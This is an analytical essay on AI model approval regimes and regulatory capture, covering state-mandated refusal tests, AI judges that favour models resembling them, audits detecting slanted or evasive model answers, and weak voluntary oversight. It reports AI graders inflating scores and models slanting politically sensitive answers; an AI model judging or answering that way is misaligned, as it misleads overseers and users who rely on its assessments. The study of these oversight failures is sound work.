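*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes both bad rules that officials wrote without industry's influence and lobbying that leads to a good rule.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems officials work on. Direct lobbying came up in 13, industry's influence on universities in 10, and companies' control of information in 9.

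Most of these experts didn't think companies had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak rules than about strict rules that keep out competitors, and only three discussed the strict kind. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs billions of dollars. An approved-model regime could produce both problems, because a regulator can exclude foreign competitors while holding domestic developers to weak rules.

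National loyalty can add to the pressure. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that lobbyists in Europe appealed to national interests to get easier rules for local companies. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company.

A regulator also has less freedom to reject a developer when there are few others. In Russia, for example, rejecting GigaChat could leave any sectors reserved for sovereign models with nothing to use. The regulator may also need the developer's own engineers to explain how the model works. One of the experts compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s and expected officials to move into industry, because few credible specialists worked anywhere else.

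*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. A ban on foreign developers worsens the last condition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central regulator would face pressure from outside the AI industry as well. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies may want it to restrict models that threaten their income.

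*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent collection of cases, identifies 27 patterns of capture and 249 examples of them in 100 news articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common patterns included the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed readings of existing law. The articles come from periods when companies had the most reason to lobby, so the count shows which tactics journalists report but not how often regulators give in.

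A checker that depends on a company can still criticise it. Huawei owned and paid for the British centre that tested its products, yet the centre's oversight board published damning reports on Huawei's software. But Britain wasn't trying to build up Huawei. A ministry that has promised its country a successful AI industry has more to lose from a bad report on a domestic model.

### Governments that set the answers

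The methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn fellow alignment researchers that they are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". Better filters and more reliable refusals help whoever decides what a model refuses. Ball and Hackemann count the use of these methods as misuse if it violates recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users.

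According to one report, China's internet regulator, the CAC, has developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The 2025 standard requires only 2,000 test questions and 500 prompts to refuse. Either the rules have eased since that report, or officials expect far more than the published minimum. The party's newspaper has also built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models.

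Ball and Hackemann list Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran among other countries whose governments have reportedly intervened in models or tried to develop ones that fit their political agenda. They rely on a report by the campaign group Freedom House and describe none of the five cases in detail, so the list is weak evidence about how any one government tests models. They also cite the Trump administration's pressure on American companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion.

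Private owners can steer models too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon changed, apparently because his company had edited its hidden instructions. A user who dislikes Grok's politics can switch to another developer's model, but switching helps much less if every developer must pass the same political test.

This kind of capture falls outside Wei and colleagues' definition, because the regulator serves its own government rather than the industry, but it still defeats the purpose of the check. If the state requires a model to give the official account of an event, an inspector will pass a model that does so, and nobody in the process is responsible for checking whether the account is true.

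Ball and Hackemann discuss two replies to their warning. The first is that governments that want censorship can simply ban a model, so they don't need alignment methods. But a compliant model is still useful to them because it gives people answers, while a ban leaves a gap that people may notice. The second is that courts and constitutions limit what a government can demand in liberal democracies. This is reasonable for countries with strong courts, though Ball and Hackemann point out that it depends on states being willing and able to enforce the rules. They doubt that any single model can be neutral and want several competing ones, as with newspapers.

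### Judges that make the same mistakes

A regulator can't pay people to read every answer in a large test, so it may use one model to grade another. Russia's draft rules already provide for this. The danger is greatest when the grader makes the same mistakes as the model being tested. Suppose that model gives 1,000 faulty answers. A grader that misses 10% of faults at random will let 100 through. If the grader makes the same mistake as the model in 400 of the cases, it will accept all 400 and miss 60 of the other 600, letting 460 through.

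Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity for multiple-choice questions called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Here *c* is the agreement between two models. For each question, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to the same option, add the products for all the options, and then average the totals over all questions. The other term, *e*, is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally accurate. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the right answer, and each question has *n* options,

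*e* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*n* − 1).

Two models with *a* = 0.8 on four-option questions should agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

The researchers then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions,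 which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues found that AI judges favour models from their own company. Goel and colleagues showed that the bias extends to any model that makes similar mistakes, so choosing a judge from a different company isn't enough to avoid it. If a Russian institute used one Qwen-based model to judge another, the score might be inflated even if unconnected companies had built the two models.

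A model also gains less from training on another model's labels when the two are similar. Goel and colleagues trained the larger model in each of 12 pairs on labels from the smaller one, which had already learned the task. Across 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, with bigger gains on tasks where the two models had differed more at the start. Developers allowed to use only similar approved models to label their training data could therefore gain less from this kind of training.

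Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. CAPA doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each question, and Jo and colleagues showed that failing to do so can exaggerate similarity. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

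Newer models show the same problem. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the usual formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for the difficulty of these pairs, as measured by a separate set of models, barely changed the correlation among frontier models generally.

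The most independent judges were weaker models. The average error correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. On a set of 300 safety comparisons, the mixed group's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On the original 400 pairs, however, those three did better than the mixed group, at 93.3% against 91.5%. A regulator would need to check which combination works best on the kind of question it handles.

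The study shows that auditors can benefit from models too weak for anyone to want as an assistant. A closed list might exclude these models because no developer would pay to have them approved. The five small models came from American, Chinese and French developers, but the study compared levels of capability rather than countries, so it doesn't show that foreign judges are more independent.

Replacing the language model with another kind of automated judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model. Human graders are slower and have their own biases, but auditors need at least a sample of their judgments to find which mistakes the automated judges share.

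### What an auditor loses without foreign models

Questions about values often have no answer key, so an auditor can look for unusual answers instead. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to DeepSeek's own R1 service and seven comparison models. Six of the seven were other developers' models, most of them Western, and the seventh was a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon.

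They used two methods to measure how far R1's answers were from other models' answers. The first calculated numerical distances in meaning, much as Jiang and colleagues had. R1's average distance was 0.056, compared with 0.023 for the other models. The second used two models to score each answer for evasion, refusal and slanted framing on a ten-point scale. R1's typical answer scored 6 points further from the middle of its comparison group than the other models' answers did according to one judge, and 7 points further according to the other. Neither method found R1 significantly unusual on sensitive American subjects.

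Amazon's copy of R1 did not stand out on the Chinese questions. Similarly, Meta's chatbot gave unusual answers about Meta, but the open-weight version of its underlying model did not. An auditor who tested only downloaded weights would have missed both cases. Testing only public services would also be a mistake, because Quelle and colleagues found that later DeepSeek models weakened claims critical of China even when an American service provided the models.

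The method's results depend on which models are used for comparison. For each question, Arbabi and Kerschbaum subtract the comparison models' median score from the audited model's score. Suppose a model's answer about Tiananmen scores 7 for evasion, other approved models also score 7, and foreign models score 1. The difference is 0 if the audited model is compared with other approved models and 6 if it is compared with foreign ones.

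| Comparison models | Median score | Deviation of the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| Four foreign | 1 | 6 |
| Four approved | 7 | 0 |
| Four approved and two foreign | 7 | 0 |
| Four approved and four foreign | 4 | 3 |

An auditor who could compare a model only with approved models would find nothing. Adding two foreign models to the comparison wouldn't change the result, because the approved models would outnumber them. The auditor would have to compare the audited model with the approved models and the foreign models separately.

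The distance test flags the model that differs most from the rest, so it can flag an honest model when the others are evasive in similar ways. Suppose one model is frank and four are evasive, with the evasive answers 0.02 apart on average and the frank answer 0.06 from each of them. The frank model's average distance from the rest is 0.06, while each evasive model's is (3 × 0.02 + 0.06) / 4 = 0.03, so the test would flag the frank model. If instead one model were evasive and the other four were frank and equally close together, it would flag the evasive one.

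Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that different comparison models could have changed their results. They suggest auditing each comparison model in turn to see whether it stands out. When they did this for the American questions, the distance test flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot, but the judges found nothing unusual in either. This check helps remove an odd model from the comparison group, but it can't reveal a slant that the whole group shares.

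An auditor without foreign models can still test domestic ones in other ways. Liu and colleagues exposed selective refusals by changing the place named in a request, which requires only one model. An auditor can also compare a model's answers in two languages, or check its answers against court records and news archives. These methods work best when the auditor already suspects a problem with a particular subject, whereas a foreign model can reveal an omission that nobody in the country knew to look for.

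### What approval can force companies to do

Supporters of approval can reply that an open market may have no independent checks. A regulator that can refuse a model can require its developer to disclose how it was built. The regulator can also test the model before the public uses it and order its withdrawal if it proves dangerous. Voluntary schemes depend on the company's agreement. Russia's draft rules would give the testing institute more access to a model than most outside researchers get from a commercial developer.

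The United States relies mostly on voluntary checks. An executive order in June 2026 gave security agencies up to 30 days to examine the most capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies can decline and that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

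The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies must have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

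The announced controls focus on models that access computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could therefore do this work well without examining the models for political slant or checking whether the six companies' models fail on the same cases.

Each company hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assurance argues that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm would gain from stricter requirements, but her concern is sound. Under an approval regime, auditors who need the ministry's licence or money face a different pressure. Auditors would be freer if neither the company nor the ministry that promotes it could choose or dismiss them.

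| Scheme | Who tests | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese filing | The developer or a company it hires, then officials | Yes, for public services |
| Russian statuses, under the draft rules | One state institute | Only for the status and the uses reserved for it |
| US review before release | Security agencies | None under the order |
| White House Accord | An auditor that the company hires | None under the accord |

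Approval regimes give governments stronger powers, but governments can have those powers without a closed list or a preference for domestic developers. Ball and Hackemann note that the EU's AI Act makes developers disclose training methods and data to the authorities. The US government had no approval regime when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. Under either system, governments cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

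The case for compulsory testing is strong where a model could help someone attack a power grid, because an independent inspector can check whether the attack works. This reasoning does not justify requiring models to express approved political opinions. A government could require all models, domestic or foreign, to pass the same security tests and let citizens choose among those that do.

### Signs of capture that outsiders can check

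Outsiders rarely see the meetings in which a regulator gives in to pressure, but they can look for signs of it in how the regulator treats applicants and critics. Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | A way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Officials keep the test secret | Developers would train their models on the questions | Publish each set of questions after replacing it |
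| No domestic applicant fails | Developers fix faults before they apply | Publish failures and withdrawals |
| Applicants can't appeal | The rules are new | Let a court or independent panel review refusals |
| Foreign researchers have no access | The state wants to protect trade secrets | Allow supervised tests and free publication of the results |
| Auditors use only approved models | Other models are unlawful or unsafe | Exempt auditors from the ban and isolate the models |

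Secrecy alone is a poor guide to whether a reviewer has been captured. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from US advocacy groups, asked President Trump to publish the framework for reviewing advanced models and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Russia plans to publish its test questions, but a public test that enforces official opinions does more damage than a secret review that can't block a model.

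The number of rejections is more informative when there are many applicants. Suppose an honest test would fail 10% of them. With four applicants, as Russia's main developers might provide, there is a 66% chance that none would fail, so a perfect record would be almost no evidence about whether the test was honest. With 133, the number of services that completed filing in China in September and October, the chance would be less than one in a million. But outsiders can't judge the test from successful filings alone, because they also need to know how many developers failed or withdrew.

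Researchers could test an approval body more directly by submitting models with known faults. Arbabi and Kerschbaum built suitable ones by training a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek and Claude. Their method detected DeepSeek's influence even when its answers made up only a quarter of the mixture. An approval body that passed such a model might lack the skill to find the fault. To test for favouritism, researchers could, with the government's permission, submit the same faulty model under a domestic company's name and a foreign one's. If only the foreign application failed, the difference couldn't be due to the model.
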